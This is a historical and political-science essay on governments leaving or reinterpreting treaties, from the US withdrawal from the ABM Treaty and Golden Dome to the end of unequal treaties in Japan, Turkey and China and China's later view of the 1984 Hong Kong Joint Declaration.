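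In 1995 American intelligence agencies judged that no new country would be able to strike the 48 contiguous states with long-range missiles for at least fifteen years. In July 1998 a commission created by Congress and chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, concluded that North Korea or Iran could do so within about five years of deciding to, perhaps with little warning. On 31 August North Korea fired a rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put a satellite into orbit, but it had a third stage that American analysts had not expected.

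The Senate passed the National Missile Defense Act by 97 votes to 3 in 1999. The act made it American policy to deploy a defence of the national territory against a limited missile attack "as soon as is technologically possible". Article I of the treaty prohibited such a defence. But the act set no date for deployment and also committed the government to seek further cuts in Russian nuclear forces, so Clinton could sign it without leaving the treaty.

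President Bill Clinton's administration tried to amend the treaty. It wanted permission for a missile defence too small to blunt a Russian attack, starting with about 100 interceptors in Alaska. Russian President Vladimir Putin refused in June 2000. In September, after two of the first three interception tests had failed, Clinton left the deployment decision to his successor.

One hundred interceptors could have done little against more than 5,000 Russian warheads, so the bargaining model implies that the two sides should have reached a deal. But Russia feared that the new site and its radars could later support a much larger defence, and Washington could not convincingly promise to stop at 100. Russia's weakness made this commitment problem worse, because Russia could not count on matching a later expansion.

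In talks through 2001, President George W. Bush proposed that both countries leave the treaty together rather than amend it. Press reports suggested that Putin would accept looser limits on testing if the treaty survived, but the two presidents did not reach an agreement.

### The notice of December 2001

On 13 December 2001, President Bush said that the treaty hindered defence against "future terrorist or rogue state missile attacks" (*Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, 2001). The formal notice, reproduced in the State Department's *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty* (2001), went to all four successor states. It cited governments and other groups that were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, and stated that recent events had shown that some of them were prepared to use such weapons against the United States.

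The last claim was the weakest, because the attackers of 11 September had used airliners, which the treaty did not cover. The missile threat was real but lay in the future, because North Korea did not test a missile that could reach the United States until 2017. Article XV, however, let the withdrawing party decide whether its reasons justified leaving.

In his response to the U.S. decision, Putin (2001) accepted that the treaty allowed the United States to withdraw. He called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, because Russian missiles could penetrate defences. The White House welcomed the statement. Knox (2001) reported that China and important American allies opposed the withdrawal. The Arms Control Association (2001), a Washington group that supports such treaties, called it "neither necessary nor prudent".

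Two days before the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, 32 members of the House of Representatives sued Bush. They argued that a president needed Congress's consent to end a treaty because the Constitution makes treaties supreme law. Judge John Bates dismissed the case that December, holding that the members had suffered no personal injury and that the dispute was a political question. They had also sued without authorisation from the House, and neither chamber had voted against the withdrawal. The dismissal let the withdrawal stand without Congress's consent.

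### START II and the Moscow Treaty

The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which the two countries had signed in 1993. That treaty would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Such missiles are attractive targets because one incoming warhead can destroy many. The Russian parliament had approved START II in 2000 on condition that the United States kept to the ABM Treaty.

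The loss of START II is the best-documented effect of the American exit, because Russia had said in advance that it would leave START II if the United States left the ABM Treaty, and then did so. But START II had never entered into force, and many Russian officers disliked it. Russia depended heavily on multiple-warhead missiles, and under START II it would have had to buy hundreds of new single-warhead missiles to match the American warhead total. The American exit gave Russia a reason to drop a treaty it might have struggled to carry out.

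In the meantime, the two presidents had signed the Moscow Treaty on 24 May 2002. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Bush had already pledged to cut American forces to that range when he announced the withdrawal. The treaty had no inspections of its own, and its limits applied only on 31 December 2012, the day it expired. Bush made a small concession by signing it, since Russia had wanted a binding treaty and he had at first thought one unnecessary.

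### Which explanation fits best

The system that the United States built supports its stated reason for leaving the treaty. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*, and has been active since 2004. The treaty allowed more interceptors, 100 at a single site. The treaty banned the sites and the nationwide coverage, but the small number of interceptors fits a defence against North Korea, not Russia. However, the threat from small states already existed in 2000, when Clinton tried to address it by amending the treaty.

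Technology had begun to matter by late 2001 because the treaty was restricting real work on missile defence, though the system was far from proven. The United States announced its withdrawal just over a week after the third successful interception in five attempts (PBS, 2001). In October the Pentagon had postponed tests involving ships' radars because they might break the treaty. The hope for such a system was much older than these tests. In a 2026 seminar, *The Golden Dome Proposal*, the physicist Frederick Lamb listed eight American missile defence programmes since the 1950s, three of which the treaty had limited.

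The clearest comparison is between the Clinton and Bush administrations. Clinton postponed deploying a missile defence and stayed in the treaty, and fifteen months later Bush announced withdrawal. Russia was no weaker in 2001 than in 2000, and the intelligence about North Korea was much the same. But Republicans had campaigned for missile defence since Reagan, and the Bush administration called the treaty a "relic" of the Cold War. The attacks of September 2001 also came between the two decisions. After them, Senate Democrats dropped an attempt to restrict missile tests that would break the treaty, which removed one obstacle to withdrawal.

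Republican doctrine explains the date of the exit better than Russian weakness does, but Reagan shared that doctrine and never left the treaty. The Soviet Union could have answered him with thousands more warheads, his allies were worried, and Congress would not pay. When George W. Bush announced the exit, Russia called it a mistake and signed a new treaty with him five months later. In the terms of the earlier model, the Soviet collapse mainly reduced the losses from leaving. It did little to raise the gains, since the United States was not trying to take anything from Russia.

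### The delayed costs: new weapons and the end of New START

In a speech on 1 March 2018, Putin announced a new heavy missile, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-armed underwater drone and a glider that manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound. He presented them as Russia's response to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

Some of the designs support Putin's 2018 claim that Russia developed the new weapons in response to the American exit. A glider can fly below the altitude at which the American interceptors work, and an underwater drone avoids them altogether. But Soviet engineers had begun work on gliders in the 1980s, in response to Reagan's programme, and the heavy missile was to replace an ageing Soviet one that Russia would have had to retire anyway. The 44 American interceptors also did not endanger Russia's force of about 1,500 deployed warheads. Putin had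 said in 2001 that the exit did not threaten Russia. He may have been playing down a decision he could not stop, or he may have used the exit in 2018 as a convenient justification for the weapons. The exit probably gave these projects more money and urgency, but nobody has shown that Russia would not have built them without it.

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries had used its only permitted extension in 2021, and Russia had suspended participation in 2023. Putin offered to keep the main limits for a time after expiry. According to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the United States was not interested because it did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was expanding its own. The newspaper adds that, for the first time since the 1970s, the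 two countries had neither an arms control treaty nor talks on one.

Each side blames the other for the expiry of New START. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from Russian state media, quotes a Russian envoy who said the treaty expired because the United States wanted to be free to expand its nuclear forces. The American government wants any new agreement to include China, which refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms talks or timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

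The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty contributed little to New START's expiry, since Russia signed New START eight years after the withdrawal. Both sides acknowledged the link between offensive and defensive weapons in New START's preamble, but they did not limit defences. China's growth and the hostility between Washington and Moscow since the invasion of Ukraine are more direct causes.

### Golden Dome

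On 27 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defence of the United States against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. He soon named it Golden Dome. The order called for interceptors in space, which the United States could not even have tested under the ABM Treaty.

SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* summarises a May 2026 Congressional Budget Office estimate that the system would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. About $720 billion of this would pay for 7,800 satellites, enough to engage ten long-range missiles launched almost simultaneously. That is 780 satellites and $72 billion per missile. The satellites have to fly low to reach a missile in its first three to five minutes of flight, so most are out of range at any moment, and each lasts only about five years. Russia has more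 than 300 such missiles, and adding ten would cost it far less than the United States would spend to counter them. This difference in cost gives an opponent a reason to build more missiles, as the negotiators feared in 1972.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says it will cost $185 billion over ten years. In September 2026 he described a smaller first goal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028 the Pentagon would connect existing systems to defend against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue" state. Newer technology would follow by 2035.

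| | ABM Treaty after 1974 | American system since 2004 | Golden Dome plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area defended | One site | Whole country, against a few missiles | Whole country, at first against small attacks |
| Interceptors | 100 | 44 | No public total |
| Interceptors in space | No testing or deployment | None | Flight tests from 2027 |

The space interceptors are still at an early stage. Officials cut five companies from parts of the competition after weak results at its first milestone, according to a Bloomberg report that CNA carried on 30 November 2026 (*SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*). The Space Force plans a test against a missile in flight in 2029 and could start buying interceptors in 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*.

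Funding is also uncertain. Senate appropriators cut the administration's $17.5 billion request for 2027 to $9.4 billion, according to *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* from the Cato Institute, which opposes the programme. The White House then asked for $5 billion in a stopgap spending bill to keep production going (Rosenberg 2026, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*). Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have questioned the programme's cost and whether the country needs it, according to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*.

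Leaving the ABM Treaty made Golden Dome legally possible, but no president ordered a defence on this scale until 23 years later. China and Russia condemned the programme in a joint statement in May 2025 for breaking the link between offensive and defensive weapons. China had begun building hundreds of new missile silos by 2021, so Golden Dome cannot have started that expansion, but it may still encourage both countries to build more than they had planned.

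## Formerly weak states end unequal treaties and capitulations

Japan, the Ottoman Empire and China wanted to end treaties with states that were still stronger than they were, unlike the United States, which left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after its treaty partner had collapsed. Historians call many of these agreements unequal treaties, because a stronger state had imposed them to gain one-sided privileges in a weaker one. Japan ended its treaties in stages between 1899 and 1911, Turkey in 1923 and China mostly in 1943.

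### What the treaties took away

Under extraterritoriality, foreigners answered to their own country's courts instead of the local ones. In 1886 the British steamer *Normanton* sank off Japan. The captain and most of the European crew escaped in the boats, but all the Japanese passengers drowned. Japanese courts could not try the captain. A British inquiry in Kobe cleared him, and a British court in Yokohama sentenced him to three months in prison only after a public outcry.

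The treaties also limited import duties. A convention of 1866 held most Japanese duties to about 5 per cent. The Ottoman government could not raise its tariff unless the great powers agreed, as Trumpener explains in *The Eve of World War I*. When it wanted to raise the rate from 8 to 11 per cent, Britain and Russia resisted because Germany favoured the increase in connection with its railway to Baghdad. Low duties left governments short of revenue and unable to protect new industries.

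In China, foreign governments ran districts, known as concessions, in cities such as Tianjin. The word also covered contracts to build railways or dig mines. By 1914 foreign companies operated 3,910 of the Ottoman Empire's 5,443 kilometres of railway, and only 54 of its 244 industrial firms were Turkish.

Most of the treaties had a most-favoured-nation clause, under which a right granted to one power passed automatically to the others. This made the privileges hard to remove, since no power wanted to give up what its rivals kept. In 1878 the United States agreed to let Japan set its own tariffs, but only if the other powers did the same, and they did not. Italy accepted a higher Ottoman tariff on the same condition when the two made peace in 1912, according to the terms in Turkey's War.

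The Ottoman sultans had not been defeated when they first granted foreigners the privileges known as capitulations. The name comes from the *capitula*, or headings, of the documents, according to a memorandum that British residents of Constantinople wrote in 1922–23 (in Qatar Digital Library's *The Capitulations*). The sultan confirmed Genoese merchants' right to govern themselves days after he took Constantinople in 1453, and a French treaty of 1535 became the model for later ones. The residents thought the early sultans granted the privileges with indifference because they did not want to deal with foreigners' internal affairs. The terms became oppressive once European governments were strong enough to stop later sultans from changing them.

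### Japan renegotiates

Japanese governments spent two decades trying to revise the treaties of 1858. In 1887 the foreign minister, Inoue Kaoru, was ready to accept foreign judges in Japanese courts in exchange for revision, but he resigned after strong opposition at home. In 1889 a nationalist threw a bomb at Okuma Shigenobu, a later foreign minister who had offered similar terms, and Okuma lost a leg. Meanwhile the government adopted a constitution and drafted legal codes on European models.

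Japan and Britain signed the *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation* in London on 16 July 1894. Article XX, as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, ended British courts in Japan and the privileges attached to them. Article XVIII merged the foreign settlements into the Japanese towns around them but confirmed foreigners' perpetual leases there. In return, British subjects could live, travel and trade anywhere in Japan, whereas the earlier treaties had largely confined them to the settlements.

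Article XXI of Britain's 1894 treaty with Japan prevented the treaty from taking effect for at least five years. Japan also promised in a separate note not to bring it into force until its new legal codes were in operation. The civil code took effect in 1898, and the treaty followed on 17 July 1899. The United States signed a similar treaty on 22 November 1894, four months after Britain (the text is in govinfo's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Empire of Japan*).

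Britain kept some control over Japan's duties through a protocol, printed in *Treaty between Great Britain and Japan*, that fixed rates on a list of British goods for as long as the treaty lasted. The treaty ran for twelve years, and either side could give notice after eleven. Japan gave notice on 17 July 1910, eleven years to the day after the treaty took effect, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation between Great Britain and Japan*. It regained control of its tariff in July 1911, seventeen years after the signing, without breaking the treaty.

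### The Ottoman decree of 1914

The Treaty of Paris of 1856 admitted the Ottoman Empire to the European community of states. *A Victorian Embarrassment* describes how this admission implied full sovereignty and so conflicted with the capitulations, which members of the British Parliament came to dispute. *From Law to Force* (Genell, 2026) finds that Ottoman officials made abolishing the capitulations a central aim from 1856 and pursued it through legal reform at home and appeals to international law.

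The Ottomans had not ended the capitulations by 1914, and their empire had just lost nearly all its European land in the Balkan Wars. Then the powers went to war with one another. On 7 August 1914 the American ambassador reported fears that the Ottoman government would use the opportunity to end the capitulations (Morgenthau 1914, *The Ambassador in Turkey (Morgenthau) to the Secretary of State*). Britain and Russia wanted the empire to stay neutral, and Germany had signed a secret alliance with it on 2 August, so both sides had reason not to offend it.

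On 9 September the Ottoman government told foreign embassies that the capitulations would end on 1 October. Its notice to Washington called them "an intolerable obstacle to all progress in the Empire". Genell describes parades and speeches across the empire, and newspapers that celebrated "independence". A German embassy message, printed in *Three Entente Powers and Turkey* (Utah Digital Newspapers), claimed that Britain, France and Russia had offered to accept abolition in exchange for neutrality, and that the Ottomans had refused. Germany had an interest in promoting this account, but an editorial in the American Journal of International Law, *The Attempt of Turkey to Abrogate the Capitulations*, also supposed that the Ottomans expected both alliances to accept abolition in exchange for neutrality.

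The editorial pointed to Russia's repudiation of the Black Sea clauses as a precedent. As in that case, the other governments objected to the method, and even Germany and Austria-Hungary protested that one party could not cancel a treaty alone. In *The Secretary of State to the Turkish Ambassador* (1914), the U.S. State Department refused to recognise the Ottoman decree.

The foreign powers did not stop the Ottoman government from ending the capitulations. On 1 October 1914 Morgenthau, the American ambassador, reported that the foreign post offices had closed and customs duties had risen without incident. Replacing the consular courts was harder. An Ottoman commission advised leaving some lawsuits involving foreigners to the consuls until new laws were ready. On 16 October Morgenthau found the government still deciding how to treat foreigners, and the interior minister had ordered that no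 foreigner be arrested without his and the justice minister's approval.

### Sèvres and Lausanne

The Ottoman Empire joined the war on Germany's side at the end of October 1914 and lost. The Treaty of Sèvres of August 1920 restored the capitulations and extended them to Allied states that had never had them. But Turkish nationalists in Ankara rejected the treaty, and it never took effect. In September 1922 they routed the Greek army in Anatolia. The French Chamber of Commerce in Constantinople complained that the Turks, "frightened and subdued" in 1918, now considered themselves the greatest military nation in the world.

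In October 1922 the British, French and Italian chambers of commerce suggested that if the Allies had to declare the capitulations abolished to satisfy Turkish pride, they should re-create the main rights in another form. The British residents were willing to give up some tax exemptions, but not their protection from Turkish courts and police.

Peace talks at Lausanne broke down in February 1923, partly over the capitulations, and resumed in April. The Allies accepted "the complete abolition of the Capitulations in Turkey in every respect" in the treaty of 24 July (quoted in Wikipedia's *Treaty of Lausanne*). Turkey made smaller concessions in return. In the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Declaration Relating to the Administration of Justice*, it agreed to employ, for at least five years, European legal counsellors from countries that had stayed out of the war. They could observe the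 courts and receive complaints, but could not interfere with the judges. A commercial convention also restricted Turkey's tariffs until 1929.

Individuals lost more than the Turkish state did. British residents estimated their war losses at well over £15 million. They reported that the nationalists had told a British-owned bank in Smyrna not to employ Greeks or Armenians. Genell notes that the sudden end of the capitulations had already changed the government's relationship with its non-Muslim subjects, some of whom had been under foreign protection.

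### China's test case against Belgium

China granted foreigners most of their privileges after military defeats in the 1840s and 1850s. Britain and the United States promised in 1902 and 1903 to give up their courts in China once they were satisfied with Chinese law. The first privileges to end were those of Germany and Austria-Hungary, which China cancelled when it declared war on them in 1917. The Soviet government gave up Russia's in 1924.

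In 1926 the government in Beijing chose a small power, Belgium, for its next attempt to end an unequal treaty. The treaty of 2 November 1865 gave Belgium consular courts and a tariff schedule. *China's Termination of Unequal Treaties*, another editorial in the American Journal of International Law, treated the case as something of a test. It traced the terms to treaties that China had accepted after the war of 1857, in which Belgium had not fought. Article 46 of the Belgian treaty let Belgium ask for changes every ten years but gave China no such right.

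China asked Belgium to accept the end of the treaty and a temporary arrangement. According to Belgium's account, preserved in U.S. State Department records, Belgium would have been left with no rights in China if nine months passed without a new treaty. Belgium proposed asking the Permanent Court of International Justice in The Hague to interpret Article 46. On 6 November 1926 a presidential order declared the treaty at an end. According to the same account, Wellington Koo issued the order as acting president and received it as foreign minister.

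China refused to join Belgium in taking the question to the court, as Phillips (1926) reported in *The Ambassador in Belgium (Phillips) to the Secretary of State*. Belgium filed alone on 25 November, which it could do because both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. On 8 January 1927 the court's president, Max Huber, ordered interim protection for Belgians in China and their property (WorldCourts, 1927). By 17 January Koo had proposed new talks and Belgium was moving to suspend the case, while reserving the right to return to court (Evening Post, 1927). Huber withdrew his order in February.

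In November 1928, Belgium signed a new treaty in which it accepted China's control of its own tariff and agreed to give up Belgian courts in China once the other main powers had given up theirs. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1929) closed Belgium's case against China the following May at Belgium's request, so the judges never ruled on whether China could end an unequal treaty by itself. China got most of what it wanted from Belgium, although the suit may have hurried China back to negotiations.

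### From tariff treaties to the treaties of 1943

The Nationalists, who took Beijing in 1928, announced that expired treaties were void and that they would negotiate replacements for the rest. On 25 July 1928 the United States recognised China's right to set its own tariffs. Britain followed in December, and Japan, the last important holdout, in May 1930. Control over tariffs was probably the easier privilege for the powers to give up, because most-favoured-nation treatment still guaranteed that none of them would pay higher duties than its rivals.

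The foreign powers were reluctant to give up their courts in China. In December 1929 the Nationalist government decreed that extraterritoriality would end on 1 January 1930. The powers treated the decree as an invitation to negotiate, and China did not enforce it. By June 1931 British and Chinese negotiators had drafted a treaty that would have ended British jurisdiction in most of the country, with Shanghai as the main temporary exception. Japan invaded Manchuria that September, and China indefinitely postponed its new rules for foreigners.

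Britain and the United States finally agreed to give up their courts and concessions in China on 11 January 1943. They wanted to encourage China to keep fighting Japan, and they gave up little that they could use, since Japan occupied Shanghai, Tianjin and most of the other ports where their courts had sat. Two days earlier, Japan had promised to give up its own privileges in an agreement with the Chinese government it had set up in Nanjing. Britain refused to return the leased part of Hong Kong, an issue that remained unsettled until 1984.

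### Egypt and the Straits

Egypt became subject to the capitulations as an Ottoman province and remained so after Turkey was free of them. Britain kept troops in Egypt and wanted its cooperation after Italy conquered Ethiopia, so in August 1936 it promised to support abolition. The powers that held the privileges agreed to abolition at Montreux, Switzerland, in May 1937. Egypt regained the right to tax foreigners and legislate for them, but its Mixed Courts, in which foreign judges sat beside Egyptians, continued until 1949. Genell dates the end of Egypt's unequal treaties to 1949.

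Turkey had gone to Montreux a year earlier to revise a different part of the Lausanne settlement. A convention of 1923 had demilitarised the Straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. In exchange, Britain, France, Italy and Japan promised in Article 18 to meet any attack there by whatever means the League of Nations Council decided. By 1936 Japan had left the League, and Italy, whose ambitions worried Turkey, was under League sanctions.

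On 11 April 1936, five weeks after Germany entered the Rhineland, Turkey asked the other parties to the 1923 Straits convention for talks. In its note, printed in Papers Past's *Fortification*, Turkey recalled that in 1923 Europe had been moving towards disarmament and foreign troops had occupied the Straits. It argued that the guarantee had become too slow and uncertain, and that the convention provided for peace and war but not for a threat of war. It also hinted that it might have to act alone.

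Eden, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that Turkey was "fully entitled" to ask and had shown respect for the rule against changing treaties unilaterally (Hansard (1936)). The New Zealand Herald's *Turkey and the Straits* (1936) contrasted Turkey's "ordinary diplomatic methods" with Germany's. On 20 July the conference produced a convention that let Turkey fortify the Straits and limited the warships that could pass through. Japan signed, but Italy did not join until 1938. *Die Neuregelung der Meerengenfrage* (1936), a German law-journal report, notes that the parties also included a detailed procedure for future revisions.

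Turkey's argument resembled the plea of fundamental change of circumstances, but it was used to open negotiations, not to justify leaving the treaty. Turkey's case was also stronger than most, because the change had weakened the guarantee it had received in exchange for disarming. Britain and France agreed partly because both wanted Turkey's friendship against Italy.

### Military strength, legal reform or rivalry

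The order of events makes it possible to compare three explanations for abolition.

| Date | Step | Weaker state's military position | Its legal system | Relations among the privileged powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1894 | Britain agrees to give up its courts in Japan | Modern army, not yet tested against China | Constitution in force, codes nearly complete | Peace; Britain wary of Russia |
| 1914 | Ottoman government cancels the capitulations | Recent defeat in the Balkans | Some French-style codes | War with one another |
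| 1920 | Sèvres restores the capitulations | Defeat and partial occupation | Little changed | One side victorious |
| 1923 | Lausanne abolishes them | Recent victory over Greece | Main new codes still to come | Allies divided and tired of war |
| 1930 | China's decree on foreign courts goes unenforced | Country only loosely united | New codes partly in force | Peace |
| 1937 | Powers agree to end Egypt's capitulations | British troops in the country | Mixed Courts with European-style codes | Growing hostility with Italy and Germany |
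| 1943 | Britain and the United States give up their courts in China | Japan occupies much of the country | Main codes in force | War with one another |

Military strength best explains the Turkish case, in which the powers that restored the capitulations in 1920 gave them up after Greece's defeat. It does not explain the Ottoman decree or the treaties of 1943, because the weaker state was in a poor military position both times. Japan's victories over China cannot have persuaded Britain, which signed nine days before the Japanese and Chinese navies first exchanged fire. But Japan's army was visibly modern before the war, so Britain may have taken its strength into account. The United States signed after Japan had taken the Chinese base at Port Arthur, but it had been willing to revise its treaties for years.

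*Legal Imperialism*, by the political scientist Turan Kayaoglu, considers all three countries and treats legal reform as the central factor. His earlier article, *The Extension of Westphalian Sovereignty* (2007), compares Japan with China and argues that Western states kept or abolished extraterritoriality depending mainly on whether the country had built a state-based legal system. Britain's insistence that Japan finish its legal codes first fits this well, as does American policy, which the 1914 editorial described as giving up courts only after satisfactory reforms. The United States also gave up its rights in Madagascar, Tunis and Zanzibar after European powers took them over. Those countries had lost their independence, so their own strength cannot be the reason, but France and Britain could press Washington in ways that local rulers could not.

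Kayaoglu's explanation fits Turkey less well. Turkey adopted a civil code based on Switzerland's in 1926, three years after Lausanne, and French merchants in 1922 still described its judges as ignorant of the law and open to bribes. Ottoman reforms since the mid-nineteenth century and the nationalists' promises of more might explain why the powers gave way, but they had not accepted unfinished reforms as sufficient before 1922. China had most of its codes by the early 1930s but waited another decade for extraterritoriality to end. Legal reform is also hard to separate from power, because a government that can run uniform courts across its territory can usually collect taxes and raise an army there too. Japan had such a government in 1894, while China did not in 1926.

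Rivalry among the powers best explains why abolition came in 1914 in the Ottoman Empire and in 1943 in China, where the two sides in the Second World War gave up their privileges within two days of each other. In peacetime, however, rivalry had protected the privileges, as when Britain and Russia resisted the Ottoman tariff increase partly to frustrate Germany. War could also delay abolition, as Japan's invasion of Manchuria did. A power seems to have made concessions when it needed the weaker state's help more than it feared giving a rival an advantage. The Ottoman government acted without the powers' consent and lost its gain when the Allies won the war. China had obtained treaties, and Britain and the United States did not try to reverse them in 1945.

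### Ending an imposed treaty and breaking a fair one

Lawyers of the time mostly ignored the difference. The 1914 editorial accepted that extraterritoriality marked a state as inferior, but addressed only whether Turkey could end it without the other parties' consent. The British residents cited the 1871 London declaration against unilateral exit, which the Ottoman government had signed.

Japan and the United States could leave their arms treaties under clauses that applied equally to both sides. China's treaty with Belgium had no such clause, and Japan's treaties of 1858 let it ask for revision but not leave. A weaker party that waited for consent might wait indefinitely, so a unilateral exit from an unequal treaty is weaker evidence that a government breaks its word than the same act under a treaty with equal exit rights.

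The stronger parties also lost privileges rather than security, which probably reduced the penalty for leaving the treaties. Britain allied with Japan in 1902, and the League of Nations admitted Turkey in 1932. But Japan and Turkey had settled their treaties by consent before then, so the other governments may have been responding to the settlements as much as to the justice of the two countries' complaints.

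It can be hard to tell which treaties were imposed. Belgium obtained by negotiation what other countries had won by war, and the sultans were strong when they first granted the capitulations. Germany also broke the Locarno Pact, which its complaint about imposed terms did not cover. A fairer test may be whether the party leaving a treaty offers terms it would accept itself. Japan's treaty of 1894 gave British and Japanese subjects the same rights to live and trade in each other's country. But two years later, after defeating China, Japan secured consular courts there for its own citizens.

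## China declares the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong a historical document

When Britain gave up its courts and concessions in China in 1943, it kept Hong Kong. China recovered the territory through the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, a treaty it negotiated freely. China has since argued that the treaty leaves it with no duties to Britain, but has never given notice of withdrawal.

### The bargain of 1984

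Britain negotiated against a deadline because its lease on the New Territories, 92 per cent of Hong Kong's land, ran out in 1997. It held Hong Kong Island and southern Kowloon permanently under nineteenth-century treaties that China considered unequal, but the UK Government (1984) explained in a September White Paper that these areas would not be viable alone. Britain had hoped to go on running the territory after 1997. China refused this in any form and made clear that it would publish its own plan if there was no agreement, which left Britain to choose between returning Hong Kong with binding terms and returning it without them.

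The two prime ministers, Margaret Thatcher and Zhao Ziyang, signed the treaty in Beijing on 19 December 1984. Refworld's *Joint Declaration of the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* gives the text. Britain declared that it would restore Hong Kong to China on 1 July 1997, and China declared its "basic policies" for the territory after that date. Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy in everything except foreign affairs and defence, with its own laws, independent courts, currency and customs. Residents would keep their freedoms of speech, press and assembly. China promised to write these policies into a Basic Law for Hong Kong and to leave them unchanged for fifty years, until 2047.

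The treaty came into force on 27 May 1985, and both governments registered it at the United Nations on 12 June, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Joint Declaration*. Registration allows a party to rely on a treaty before United Nations bodies but does not enforce it. The Joint Declaration has no withdrawal clause and no provision for taking disputes to court. China had accepted in advance the jurisdiction of the earlier court that Belgium used, but it has not done so for the International Court of Justice, so Britain would need China's consent to bring a case there. British and Chinese officials discussed how to carry out the treaty in a Joint Liaison Group, but the group had no supervisory role and its work ended on 1 January 2000.

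The timing of the two sides' obligations also favoured China. Britain fulfilled its main promise by handing over Hong Kong on 1 July 1997, the day China's fifty-year commitment began. After that, Britain had nothing left to withhold if China broke its side of the agreement.

### How the balance moved

The table gives rounded figures in current dollars at market exchange rates. China's figures exclude Hong Kong.

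| | 1984 | 1997 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's output | $260 billion | $960 billion | $12.3 trillion |
| Britain's output | $460 billion | $1.6 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| China's output relative to Britain's | 0.6 times | 0.6 times | 4.6 times |
| Hong Kong's output | $34 billion | $177 billion | $341 billion |
| Hong Kong's output relative to China's | 13% | 18% | 3% |

By this measure, relative power barely changed between the signing and the handover. Nearly all of the shift came after Britain had carried out its side of the agreement. The local military balance had not changed much either, since Britain could not have held Hong Kong against China in 1984. China's economic weight grew, which increased what Britain might lose in a dispute.

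As Hong Kong's share of China's output shrank, China also had relatively less to lose there. A newspaper commentary of 6 June 2017, which Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou keeps on its website, has a section headed "Hong Kong's contribution to the country is getting smaller and smaller". The writer compared Hong Kong's autonomy to the stage in China's economic reforms when subsidised state firms operated beside private ones, and argued that such an arrangement should change with the times. This was one commentator's opinion. Hong Kong is also more useful to China than its share of output suggests, because mainland companies raise foreign capital there.

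### From "void" to "historical document"

In late 2014, while protesters demanding free elections occupied streets in Hong Kong, the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee planned a visit to examine how China was carrying out the Joint Declaration. China's deputy ambassador in London, Ni Jian, told the committee's chairman, Sir Richard Ottaway, that its members could not enter Hong Kong. Ottaway had brought the editor of Hansard, Parliament's official record, to take down the conversation. He told the Commons on 2 December that China argued the declaration was "now void" and had covered only the years from 1984 to 1997, according to Parallel Parliament (2014).

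Those were Ottaway's words for what Ni had said. Hua Chunying, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, made the narrower claim that Britain had "no authority and no right to oversight" (South China Morning Post, *China says British complaints over Hong Kong visit ban useless*). The columnist Frank Ching thought it highly unlikely that "void" was China's formal position, pointing out that the same ministry had just published a sophisticated legal paper on the South China Sea (*Beijing's broken promise on Hong Kong democracy shattered our trust*).

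The foreign ministry went further on 30 June 2017, when a reporter from the Chinese newspaper Global Times asked its spokesman, Lu Kang, about British foreign secretary Boris Johnson's statement that Hong Kong's future success would depend on the rights in the declaration. In the literal translation on Language Log, Lu called the declaration "a historical document" that "does not have any practical significance", and said that it placed no binding limit on how the central government ran Hong Kong. He added that Britain had no sovereignty over the territory and no right to rule or supervise it. Huanqiu, the newspaper's website, also quoted him as hoping that the foreign critics would recognise reality.

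The ministry's English version applied the remark only to "the arrangements during the transitional period", the limit Ku and Mair disagreed about. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law, called that translation simply wrong. That reading would also have made the statement almost pointless, since nobody was claiming that the pre-1997 arrangements still bound Beijing.

Eight days later Xu Hong, the head of the ministry's treaty department, took a softer line, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing says Sino-British treaty on Hong Kong handover still binding*. He said China had never denied that the declaration was a treaty, and that it was "not without" binding effect. But he considered the policies on Hong Kong a unilateral statement by China, over which Britain had no say, and said China would keep them because of the Basic Law, not the treaty. Clarke did not see this as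 a retreat, because Xu still denied that anything in the declaration limited what China could do now.

Later Chinese statements have followed Xu's position. In June 2020 Hua called the declaration a unilateral policy statement, not a promise to Britain, and said China therefore could not have violated any international obligation, as Kwon reported in *China says "UK should not interfere in China's internal affairs"*. By March 2026 the embassy in London was describing the declaration as "essentially about" China's resumption of sovereignty (Chinese Embassy in the UK's *Embassy Spokesperson on the UK's Six-monthly Report on Hong Kong* (2026)). In October it told reporters that Hong Kong's legal order rests on the Chinese constitution and the Basic Law, not on the declaration, according to Infobae's *China acusa a Reino Unido de injerencia en Hong Kong* (2026).

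### What the text supports

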